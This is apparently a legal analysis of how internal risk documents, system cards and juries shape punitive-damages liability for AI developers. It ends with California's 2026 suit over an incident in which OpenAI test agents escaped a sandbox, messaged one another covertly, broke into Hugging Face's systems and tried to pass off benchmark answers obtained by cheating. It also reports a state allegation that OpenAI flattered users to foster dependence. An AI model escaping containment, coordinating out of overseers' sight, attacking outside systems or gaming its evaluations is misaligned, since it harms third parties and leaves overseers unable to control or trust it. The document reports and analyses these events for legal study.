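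It would be different if she had studied the evidence and concluded that the instructions were harmless. Under *Farmer*, that honest belief would protect her even if it were mistaken. Plaintiffs would then look for signs that she was less confident than she claims, such as a message in which she asked what would happen if the red team was right.

Incidents in 2026 have made some of these doubts much harder to maintain. Before July, a developer could call it speculative that AI agents would leave a test and attack somebody else's computers. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed that four of its models had entered outside systems during tests. Nobody at either company can now sincerely doubt that this is possible. Staff can still disagree about how often it will happen and whether new safeguards will prevent it.

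Whether a warning shows awareness depends partly on when it appeared. The talc judges refused to treat studies published after Echeverria's diagnosis as proof that the company had acted with malice before it. Likewise, the Hugging Face incident is not evidence of what OpenAI was aware of when it released a model in May 2026, though test results from before that release might be. For a release in October, the incident is good evidence against OpenAI and some evidence against a rival whose staff had read about it. The rival could reply that its own agents were different, and that reply would be stronger if it had tested them.

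Human extinction is still a forecast, and the evidence on biological weapons still comes mostly from written tests and small trials. A developer could therefore call those dangers speculative with some justification, but might have no such defence to a claim about hacking. The talc judges contrasted their case with *Pfeifer v. John Crane* (2013), in which a California court upheld a finding of malice because the company sold asbestos when it was already widely accepted to cause cancer. The evidence on attacks by AI agents is moving quickly towards that level of acceptance.

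## How juries treat internal risk documents

Juries awarded punitive damages in the talc, Roundup and motorcycle cases, and judges later reduced or removed them. A developer with a good legal argument may therefore still lose at trial, because jurors can read its documents much more harshly than a judge would.

### The Ford Pinto

On 28 May 1972, Lilly Gray was driving 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw on a California freeway when her six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled. Another car hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour, and the Pinto burst into flames. Gray died, and Grimshaw suffered severe burns to his face and body. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), the California Court of Appeal described what the jury learned about Ford, but it took the evidence in the light most favourable to the plaintiffs, as appeal courts do after a verdict.

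Ford's own crash tests had shown that a rear impact at 21 miles per hour could push the fuel tank forward and puncture it. For $15.30 per car, Ford could have added a stronger rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more crush space. These changes would have made the tank safe at 34 to 38 miles per hour, which would probably have been enough to save Gray.

Two internal reports were especially damaging. In September 1970, Ford's chassis design office wrote that the Pinto would have the "most difficulty" of any Ford line in meeting a proposed federal standard on fuel leaks. In April 1971, six months before Ford built Gray's car, engineers recommended waiting from 1974 until 1976 to fit all Ford cars with a protective "flak suit" or a bladder for the tank. Either would have cost $4 to $8 per car, and the delay would save $20.9 million.

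The plaintiffs could also prove who had received this information. One vice president chaired the meeting that discussed the April report, another attended, and both had authority to approve the Pinto for release. Harley Copp, the former executive in charge of crash testing, testified that top management went ahead knowing that the tank was vulnerable and that the fixes were cheap. His successor admitted that the test results had gone up the chain of command. In the water-plant example, the equivalent would be proof that the head of the launch team received the score, knew a filter was available and chose to delay using it.

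Copp also said that Ford had forced him out in 1976 for speaking up about safety, while Ford blamed his absences and poor work. The appeal judges held that his dismissal was relevant to malice, even though it came years after Ford designed the car. An AI developer that pushes out a safety researcher could face the same kind of evidence.

The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge ordered a new trial unless he accepted $3.5 million in punitive damages, and the Court of Appeal upheld both that figure and the finding of malice. Grimshaw did not have to prove malice by clear and convincing evidence, a requirement California added in 1987, so the same case would be somewhat harder to win today.

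### The memo that people remember

Most people remember the Pinto for a different document. According to Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), Ford waited eight years to improve the car because an internal analysis that "places a dollar value on human life" had found the changes unprofitable. Ford did write such an analysis, in 1973. It priced 180 burn deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700:

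180 × $200,000 + 180 × $67,000 + 2,100 × $700 ≈ $49.5 million

Against that benefit, Ford set the cost of an $11 modification to 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million.

But Ford prepared this analysis for the federal safety regulator, which was considering a rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. It covered cars and light trucks from every manufacturer, and it estimated the cost of the accidents to society, not what Ford would pay in lawsuits. It took its value for a death from the regulator's own work. The analysis also could not have influenced the design of a car that burned in 1972. Gary Schwartz, a law professor, made these points in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991).

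Even with the story corrected, a jury could conclude that Ford had decided to save money at the expense of its customers' safety. The April 1971 report concerned Ford's own cars, and managers discussed it before Ford built Gray's car. Judging by the court's description, the report compared the price of a fix with the savings from delaying it and put no dollar value on a life.

By contrast, a second Pinto jury acquitted Ford in 1980. Prosecutors had charged the company with reckless homicide after three teenagers died in Indiana in 1978. Richard Epstein, a law professor, describes how steady bad publicity inflamed local feeling before the trial, which Ford got moved to another town. The judge kept many of Ford's older internal documents from the jury, and Ford presented evidence of its efforts to recall the cars. The prosecutors also had to prove recklessness beyond a reasonable doubt, so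 the acquittal can't be attributed to the missing documents alone.

### Philip Morris

Jurors in tobacco cases had a much longer record of company research to consider. In 1961 Helmut Wakeham, then Philip Morris's head of research, told the company's research and development committee that there were carcinogens in "practically every class of compounds in smoke". For decades afterwards, the industry said publicly that nobody had proved smoking caused cancer.

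Betty Bullock, who had smoked for 45 years, sued Philip Morris in California after she developed lung cancer. In 2002 a Los Angeles jury found the company liable for fraud and other wrongs, and awarded her $850,000 in compensation and $28 billion in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $28 million. The Court of Appeal then ordered a new trial on the amount of punitive damages, because the judge should have told jurors not to punish Philip Morris for harm to other smokers. A second jury awarded $13.8 million in 2009, and the Court of Appeal upheld that award in 2011.

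The second jury punished Philip Morris for the same conduct as the first, but its award was about one two-thousandth of the size. The finding that the company deserved punishment stood throughout.

### Meta and YouTube

The social media trials of 2026 are a closer comparison for AI developers, because the evidence included a technology company's own research on its users. The first plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian identified as K.G.M. or Kaley, said she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and that compulsive use contributed to her depression and anxiety. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial, but Meta and YouTube did not.

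*Meta faces tough test as Calif. social media addiction trial reaches midpoint* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that the jury saw research in which Meta's researchers acknowledged that unhealthy use of social media made some adolescents more likely to develop mental health problems. The researchers listed poor self-esteem, negative body image and online bullying among the risks. This research is good evidence that people at Meta were aware of a danger to teenagers.

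Many of the most memorable documents concerned the business rather than harm to users. In one email, an employee wrote that "Mark has decided that the top priority for the company in 2017 is teens". An attached presentation called children under 13 a "big bet". Another document put the present value of losing teenage users at $12 billion. These documents show that Meta had a motive for ignoring the harm, but they don't prove that anyone thought Instagram was harmful. Jurors may not distinguish motive from awareness.

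Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, put several of these documents to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg testified that the company had once made time spent a goal but later shifted its focus to "utility and value". Meta mainly disputed causation, pointing to Kaley's troubled home life and arguing that her problems would have existed without Instagram. The companies also insisted there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

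The jury found for Kaley in March after nine days of deliberation. Her lawyers said the vote was ten to two (Yuan, 2026, *Meta, YouTube must pay $6m in Calif. damages over youth's mental health*). Meta and YouTube had to pay $6 million in total, with Meta responsible for 70 percent. Each company's punitive damages equaled its compensatory damages.

The jurors' answers are weaker evidence of the company's awareness than the headlines suggested. One question on the YouTube *Verdict Form* (2026) was whether the company knew or should reasonably have known of the danger, which is the negligence standard.

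The question on punitive damages, on a separate *Verdict Form*, was stricter. The jury answered "yes" when asked whether Kaley had proved by clear and convincing evidence that each company acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". The form had a single box for all three, so it doesn't show whether the jurors found conscious disregard of a danger or deliberate concealment.

When Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict in June, she found substantial evidence that Meta had shown "a willful and conscious disregard for the rights and safety of its minor users", according to *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026) by the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents Kaley. She also wrote that there was evidence YouTube had put profits ahead of children's safety. Both companies promised to appeal (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google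 Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*), and Meta did so in July (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)).

Victoria, one of two jurors who spoke to reporters, said in AFP's *He's the guru* that Zuckerberg had changed his testimony "back and forth", which "didn't sit well with us". She also said that the jury had looked closely at what the platforms did to prevent harm, and had wanted the companies "to feel it". Her account suggests that an executive's explanation of a document can matter as much as the document. But she was one juror speaking after the event, and people do not always explain their own decisions well.

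The day before, a New Mexico jury had ruled against Meta in a case about misleading consumers. The state argued that Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. According to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026), jurors found thousands of violations and imposed a $375 million penalty, and in August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address the harm. In a CNBC report reposted by Currier, Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, said that Meta's internal findings seemed to contradict the way it portrayed itself in public.

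Later that month, two weeks into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with most of the states. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reports that Meta must pay $12.19 billion over ten years under the main agreement, and more if its rivals accept similar terms. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability. It calculated that losing could cost as much as $1.4 trillion, and a company facing a penalty of that size might settle even a case it expected to win. Federal Rule of Evidence 408 generally prevents later plaintiffs from using a settlement to prove the disputed claims.

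In October Meta settled with a second young plaintiff in the middle of her trial (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). Such settlements make verdicts a poor sample of how juries treat internal risk documents. If companies tend to settle the cases with the worst documents, the public record understates how harshly juries would treat those documents.

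| Case | Compensation | Jury's first punitive award | Multiple of compensation | Punitive award after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Grimshaw* | $2.5 million | $125 million | 50 | $3.5 million |
| *Bullock* | $850,000 | $28 billion | 33,000 | $13.8 million, from a second jury |
| *K.G.M.* | $3 million | $3 million | 1 | $3 million, with Meta's appeal filed |

The size of an award is hard to predict. In these three cases, the finding that a company deserved punishment has held up better on appeal than the amount, partly because appeal judges defer to jurors on disputed facts. That finding can also be overturned, as the talc cases show.

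### Does analysing a risk make punishment worse?

Researchers can test how a particular document affects jurors by giving different groups cases that are identical except for that document. A real trial can't show what the same jury would have done without it.

In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi gave about 500 jury-eligible adults short descriptions of a carmaker whose vehicles had a defect that caused fatal fires. In some versions, the company compared the cost of a repair with the value of the lives it would save and decided against the repair. In another, it left the defect alone without doing any such analysis. Participants wanted to punish the company more when it had done the analysis, and awards tended to be higher when it had put a higher value on each life. Viscusi attributed the higher awards to jurors using the company's figure as a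 starting point and feeling that the penalty had to exceed it.

This is uncomfortable for anyone who wants companies to study their risks. But the company in Viscusi's scenarios analysed the danger and then left it in place, so the experiment provides little evidence about how jurors would treat a company that found a danger and fixed it. Participants also read a summary alone, without hearing witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. A safety evaluation that reports a refusal rate also differs from Viscusi's analysis because it doesn't put a monetary value on life. A memo comparing the cost of a two-week delay with the expected cost of lawsuits would be much closer to the analysis in his scenarios.

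Viscusi and several colleagues later collected their research in *Punitive Damages: How Juries Decide* (2002). In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to rely on this research because Exxon had paid for some of it. The funding is a good reason to want replications by other researchers, though it does not make the results wrong.

### Knowing how the story ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how predictable it was. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested its effect on legal judgments in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Some participants decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Others learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and decided whether the city had been negligent. Both groups had essentially the same evidence about the risk, and the precaution was worthwhile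 if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10 percent.

Only 24 percent of people who didn't know about the flood thought the city should take the precaution, but 57 percent of those who knew about it found the city negligent for not doing so. Those who knew about the flood also thought it had been more likely.

That experiment concerned negligence, but Reid Hastie, David Schkade and John Payne (1999) found a similar effect on punitive damages in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*. Their case involved a railway that wanted to keep running trains on a dangerous stretch of mountain track. People who knew that a train had derailed and spilled a toxic chemical were much more likely to side against the railway than people who had to judge the danger in advance.

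Hindsight bias is well established, though its size varies. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of about 0.39 standard deviations, which is small to moderate. Hindsight bias could easily decide a close case, though it will not make a jury call every accident reckless.

In a recklessness case, hindsight can make the risk look larger than it was, which can affect whether jurors find it substantial. It can also make the danger look obvious, so jurors may infer that the defendant must have noticed it. The head of the launch team may honestly have thought an attack on a water plant was unlikely, but the jurors will know that people in a small town fell ill.

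### Telling reckless from knowing

In *Sorting Guilty Minds*, Francis Shen and colleagues (2011) tested whether ordinary people can apply the Model Penal Code's mental states. Participants read short stories whose wording signalled the state of mind of a character who caused harm. They recognised purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct well but did not reliably distinguish knowing from reckless conduct, even when given the Code's definitions.

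That confusion matters little in a suit for recklessness, where proof of knowledge would also suffice, but it matters more in a criminal case where the more serious charge requires knowledge. The more important distinction in a civil case is between negligence and recklessness, and the results on that distinction are fairly reassuring. However, the stories more or less told participants what the character was thinking, while real jurors have to work that out from emails and testimony.

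A later paper by Matthew Ginther and colleagues, *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018), came closer to that task. In six studies, people inferred from the circumstances whether a character was aware of a fact, such as that a briefcase contained drugs. They applied the Code's categories largely as its drafters expected, but they often thought recklessness was enough for punishment where the law requires knowledge.

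It is not clear that anyone has run a comparable experiment with an AI developer's risk documents. Research on AI and liability has mostly concerned the users of AI systems. For example, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors who followed or rejected an AI system's advice. A useful experiment would vary whether a developer had tested for a danger, what it found and whether it added a safeguard.

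### A system card after a disaster

The trials and experiments suggest that jurors will judge a company harshly if it wrote down a danger, could have reduced it cheaply and chose not to. A system card that reports a failed test and a missing safeguard would fit that description. If other jurors think like Victoria, they will also want to know whether the safeguards described in the card worked.

A long card creates a particular problem with hindsight. Suppose a developer lists 100 separate dangers and each has an independent 1 percent chance of hurting somebody. The chance that at least one of them does is:

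1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If an internal document describes 100 risks and one of them later causes an accident, the plaintiffs' lawyer can read jurors the paragraph that appears to predict it. The defence would want jurors to see the other 99 paragraphs too, because they show how the danger looked before anyone knew which risk would materialise. That could backfire if the jury concludes that a company with 100 worries should have delayed the release.

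A public card also differs from much of the evidence against Philip Morris and Meta, because the plaintiffs in those cases could contrast private research with public reassurance. If a developer published the failed test before release, a jury has less reason to think that the developer was hiding something. The jury may still be angry that the developer released the model anyway. The eight states suing OpenAI allege a similar contrast, and Bernard and Hendrix note that the states' suits closely resemble the claims against Meta. For instance, the states allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to make users dependent on its models.

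Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* also applies the Meta verdicts to OpenAI. It cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's view that developers cannot fully understand or predict their models, and reasons that, if he is right, developers cannot call the resulting failures unpredictable. This argument may help prove negligence but, like a general warning about AI, it is weak evidence that a developer was aware of a particular danger. The article adds that a product liability claim needs a specific defect, such as Instagram's infinite scroll. A system card may help identify one, but saying that the model is unpredictable is probably too general.

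### Instructions, split trials and judges

The simplest remedy is for the judge to warn jurors about hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski tried this with a third group, who were also asked to consider how else events might have turned out, but the instructions made no significant difference. Merrie Jo Stallard and Debra Worthington (1998) had more success with a warning in the defence lawyer's closing argument, which told jurors not to be "Monday morning quarterbacks". A developer's lawyer can do the same without any rule change, although the plaintiff's lawyer can respond.

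A more ambitious option is to split the trial. California already lets a defendant keep evidence of its wealth from the jury until the jury has found malice, oppression or fraud. *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages* is the state's standard instruction for the first phase of such a trial. Splitting the trial this way may stop jurors from ruling against a company because it is rich, but they would still see its internal risk documents in the first phase, because they need those to decide on malice.

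A court could go further and have the jury decide negligence, causation and compensation before it hears any evidence offered only to prove awareness. In the water-plant case, jurors would decide whether the release was careless without seeing the launch team's messages. The separation would be imperfect because the failed test is also relevant to negligence. Splitting the trial might also backfire on defendants. *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Stephan Landsman, Shari Diamond and colleagues, 1998) reports an experiment in which juries that reached the punitive stage of a split trial tended to award more.

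Some reformers want judges to set the amount of punitive damages. In Kansas, for example, the jury decides whether the defendant deserves punishment, and the judge decides how much it must pay. That could prevent another $28 billion award, but the jury would still decide what the company knew.

Researchers disagree about whether judges would decide differently. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues (2002) studied a year of trials in 45 large American counties and found no substantial evidence that judges and juries differed in how often they awarded punitive damages, or in how the awards related to compensation. Joni Hersch and Viscusi (2004) found that juries awarded punitive damages more often than judges did, and in larger amounts. The comparison is difficult because judges and juries hear different cases. Judges are also prone to hindsight bias. Chris Guthrie, Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich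 (2001) told 167 federal magistrate judges how an appeal had turned out, which made the judges much more likely to say they would have predicted that result.

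## Whether testing or publishing less avoids proof

If juries punish companies for what they wrote down, developers might write down less. One objection to using system cards as proof of awareness is that it penalises developers who look for danger and report it, while companies that never looked have no findings to hand over.

Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that fear of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Companies already have commercial reasons not to look for faults in their products. Lawsuits give them another, because a testing record can help victims prove that the product caused their injuries and can expose the company to punitive damages by showing that it was aware of the risk. Ramakrishnan finds this especially troubling for AI because developers have so much of the expertise that society largely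 relies on them to discover the dangers.

The same record can also help a company defend itself, because a developer that ran no tests cannot say that its model passed them. In its answer to the *Raine* complaint, OpenAI said that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed.

Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, starts from the rule that people are generally liable in negligence only for harm that someone could reasonably have foreseen. Rane argues that ordinary users cannot predict how an AI system will misbehave, while its developer often could, with enough time and money, but has little incentive to try. Rane overstates the secrecy, writing that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no tests of how their models could go wrong. Their system cards include such tests. That mistake does not undermine the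 argument about incentives, but the argument is weaker than it looks because courts ask what a reasonable developer would have foreseen. A company therefore cannot make a harm unforeseeable just by refusing to look for it.

### Two developers with the same weakness

Suppose two developers are about to release similar models that would each help strangers attack a water plant. Only one developer tests for this. The figures that follow are invented.

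Without a better filter, each model has a 2 percent chance of contributing to an attack that does $100 million of damage. The test costs $200,000. Adding the filter costs $1 million, including the delay, and cuts the chance of an attack to 0.2 percent. After an attack, victims have a 50 percent chance of proving negligence if the developer did not test. If it saw the bad result and released the model anyway, they have a 90 percent chance of compensation and a 50 percent chance of a further $300 million in punitive damages. If it added the filter, they have a 20 percent chance of compensation and no chance of punitive damages.

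| Developer's choice | Testing and filter | Expected compensation | Expected punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not test | $0 | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |
| Tests, releases anyway | $200,000 | $1.8 million | $3 million | $5 million |
| Tests, adds the filter | $1.2 million | $40,000 | $0 | $1.24 million |

Not testing saves the company $240,000 compared with finding and fixing the weakness. But the expected damage to other people is $2 million from the untested model and $200,000 from the model with the filter, so testing would be cheaper for society as a whole.

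Lawyers fear the $5 million total, and Viscusi's study suggests that the fear is realistic, because mock jurors punished a carmaker more when it had analysed a danger and left it in place. But the developer in that case pays for releasing a model it knew to be dangerous, and it could have avoided most of the $5 million by adding the filter.

A developer's incentive to skip testing depends on how courts treat developers that remain ignorant of the risk. If a developer that skipped testing had more than a 62 percent chance of losing a negligence case, or more than a 4 percent chance of facing punitive damages, testing and adding the filter would become the cheapest choice.

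### Negligence without a test result

Because negligence does not require awareness, victims can still sue a developer that never tested. Ramakrishnan disputes law professor Gabriel Weil's argument that negligence cannot cover dangers that scientists do not yet know how to predict or prevent. A company can be negligent simply for releasing a product whose remaining risk is too great. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court likewise held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

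Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer, when sued over a model's dangerous misbehaviour, argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. The developers instead argued that they had taken reasonable precautions, which is much harder to argue if they have not run tests.

Victims of an untested model have a more serious problem with causation. They normally have to prove that the missing test would have made a difference, and the developer can reply that the test might have missed the weakness. Courts sometimes relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court may infer that the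 negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan would go further and let jurors infer negligence from the behaviour itself when a model does something plainly wrong, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide. Product liability law already has a similar rule, but this one would be new in negligence law.

A developer can also make causation harder to prove by publishing its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone can then run the model privately. If hackers use it, their victims may never prove which model the hackers used. A developer that instead runs the model on its own servers can log what people ask. Ramakrishnan points out that choosing the riskier kind of release without a good reason may itself be negligent.

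### Willful blindness

A developer that avoids a test because it fears the result may be willfully blind. According to the opinion in the leading American case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the French company SEB had a U.S. patent on a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong, where it carried no U.S. patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's design. He missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began supplying its fryers to an American competitor of SEB.

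SEB had to prove that Pentalpha knew the American sales infringed a patent. The U.S. Supreme Court held that disregarding a known risk was not enough but that willful blindness was. A defendant is willfully blind if it believes "there is a high probability that a fact exists" and takes "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact".

Pentalpha met both requirements. Its chief executive was a named inventor on numerous U.S. patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually lack U.S. markings. The justices could think of no motive for withholding information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

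Suppose the developer's previous model failed the water-plant test badly. An engineer writes that the new one will probably do worse, and the head of the launch team cancels the test so that no bad result is on file when she approves the release. If she believed the engineer, she thought failure was highly probable and acted to avoid confirming it. A start-up that had never heard of the test would meet neither requirement.

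The law is less clear when a developer knows about a standard test and never schedules it. The Supreme Court criticised the lower court for accepting "deliberate indifference" without requiring any active effort to avoid the truth. But a footnote in FindLaw's copy of the opinion quotes an Eighth Circuit decision under which a person is deliberately ignorant if she had notice that a crime was particularly likely and "intentionally failed to investigate". On that view, a recorded decision not to test might be enough to show deliberate ignorance.

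Justice Anthony Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected that willful blindness is not knowledge and that how blameworthy it is may depend on why someone chose not to look. The reason matters for AI because some tests are dangerous. The surest way to find out whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen is to let a novice try, and a developer that refuses because of that danger has a much better reason than one that skips a test to avoid delaying a launch.

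### When failing to test is reckless

Willful blindness is treated as a substitute for knowledge, so it is harder to prove than recklessness. If the head of the launch team thought there was a 30 percent chance that the model would fail, she may not have considered failure highly probable, as willful blindness requires. She could still have been reckless in releasing the model without checking it, if she understood how a failure would affect people near a water plant.

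Other companies' disclosures make a developer's awareness of risk easier to prove, even if it tests or publishes less itself. A developer whose safety staff have read rivals' system cards knows that models with similar abilities have given dangerous help, and it probably knows which tests would reveal the problem. Monsanto's reluctance to run studies that might have shown whether Roundup causes cancer counted against it in much the same way.

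So the developer in the table that does not test probably faces some chance of punitive damages, and a chance above 4 percent removes its advantage. A company whose staff never thought about the danger keeps the advantage, unless the court applies an objective test.

### Testing but publishing less

A developer could instead keep testing but stop publishing. Plaintiffs would then have less material for a complaint, and some cases might never reach discovery. If a case did, the test logs and messages would still exist, and having lawyers direct the red teaming would protect only some of them from disclosure. Deliberately hiding a bad result could also count as fraud under California's punitive damages law. Laws such as California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act also limit this option by requiring some developers to publish safety information or give it to regulators.

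Developers have changed what they publish, though not all in the same direction. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card the following month. In Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. New questions and newly included companies may explain part of that fall.

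Anthropic, on the other hand, added a disclosure under the third version of its safety framework, when it began publishing Risk Reports on the catastrophic risk from its AI systems alongside the system cards for individual models. OpenAI's stated reason for not publishing a GPT-4.1 system card had nothing to do with lawsuits. The reasons for the other changes are mostly unknown, and haste or commercial secrecy could explain a missing document as easily as fear of liability.

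### Confidential reports in medicine and aviation

Lawmakers have dealt with a similar problem in hospitals and aviation by protecting some safety reports. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, an American hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to a registered patient safety organisation. Patients who sue generally cannot obtain that analysis, but they can still get their medical records and question staff. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that the Act did not protect incident reports that state law already required.

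It is unclear whether the Act led staff to report more errors. In 2019 the inspector general of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services found that 59 percent of general hospitals in Medicare worked with one of these organisations, and nearly all of those found it valuable. This doesn't show what the hospitals would have reported without the arrangement.

In aviation, the protection mainly covers individuals. Since 1976 pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration cannot use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty even if the agency learns of the violation some other way.

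Airlines get less protection. After a Comair flight crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, a federal judge refused to recognise a privilege for reports made to the airline's own voluntary reporting programme. Another judge had recognised a limited privilege for such reports in litigation over a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia.

The best evidence that protection increases reporting comes from Denmark, where a 2001 law gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity from punishment for most mistakes they reported. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) says the Danish air traffic service received 980 reports in the following year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the increase cannot be attributed to confidentiality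 alone.

A separate federal law bars parties from using a National Transportation Safety Board accident report in a lawsuit for damages over that accident. The Board applies the ban to its conclusions about the cause but not to its factual reports, which can be used as evidence. Its investigators can also testify about what they found, and the airline's own records remain available. The law keeps jurors from simply adopting the Board's conclusions, but there is little reason to think it makes airlines report more.

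### An AI version

Applying the hospital rule to pre-release tests could hide much of the proof that a developer knew of a risk. In the water-plant case, victims might still get the test log as an original record. But the safety manager's summary and the launch team's discussion of it, which show who understood the danger, could count as protected analysis. A developer could also move its frankest conversations into the protected channel.

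A rule closer to the aviation system would hide less evidence. Suppose a developer's agents escape from a test and break into another company's computers. An employee could report this to a neutral body, which would remove names and warn other developers. Nobody could punish the employee for the report or use it in court, but plaintiffs could still obtain the developer's logs and the records of any later release. The warning would even help some plaintiffs, since developers that received it could no longer say they had not been warned.

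The U.S. government has considered protections like these without adopting a position. In *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, asked whether AI companies that disclose incidents should get some protection from liability. Few commenters addressed such protections, and some doubted that AI companies should have them. NTIA also suggested considering protection for safety information that companies share with one another.

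Rane would reward testing differently. Courts would presume that an AI system behaves unpredictably, and its developer would have to answer with published analyses, independent tests and data that others could check. This might help a careful developer defend a negligence suit, but it would do little against a claim of recklessness, because a published analysis of a danger still proves awareness of it. Rane suggests that a self-driving car company could reduce its responsibility for later accidents by publicly disclosing that its cars have trouble with pedestrians, but a pedestrian who has never read the disclosure has not agreed to the risk.

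To discourage developers from staying ignorant of risks, Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that injures someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent evaluators. In the worked example, doubling the compensation owed by the developer that did not test would raise its expected bill to $2 million, compared with the $1.24 million cost of testing and adding the filter. But extra damages do not deter a company from risking a catastrophe so large that ordinary compensation would already bankrupt it. Partly for that reason, Ramakrishnan concludes that the law should require developers to investigate their risks and give officials or independent experts the power to check that they do so before anyone is hurt.

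## California's 2026 complaint against OpenAI as a test case

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The case brings together most of the evidence discussed so far, because OpenAI's executives had warned about AI for years and the company has published a detailed account of what its staff noticed before the attack. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on the complaint. The state can win without proving that OpenAI was reckless.

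### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn software flaws into working attacks, and ran it in a sandbox, a computing environment designed to keep the models off the internet. It also left off some of its usual safeguards, because refusals would have prevented the test from measuring the models' full ability.

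According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out of the sandbox and, with no human directing them, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

The agents, which OpenAI intended to work separately, had found a way to leave one another messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied them over six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of the three work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports their finding that 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000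 messages and 700 joined the attack.

The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many agents already had answers obtained by cheating and were trying to learn from Hugging Face how to make those answers look legitimate. OpenAI's scoring program did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

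Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was safe. OpenAI's security team found the agents after an alert on 19 July and linked them to the attack on 20 July. The enquiry of 17 July is fairly good evidence that OpenAI did not yet know about its part in the attack.

Recklessness depends on what OpenAI was aware of beforehand, and it does not require a wish to hurt anyone. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent", but that would not help OpenAI much against a claim of recklessness.

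### What the state alleges

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky.

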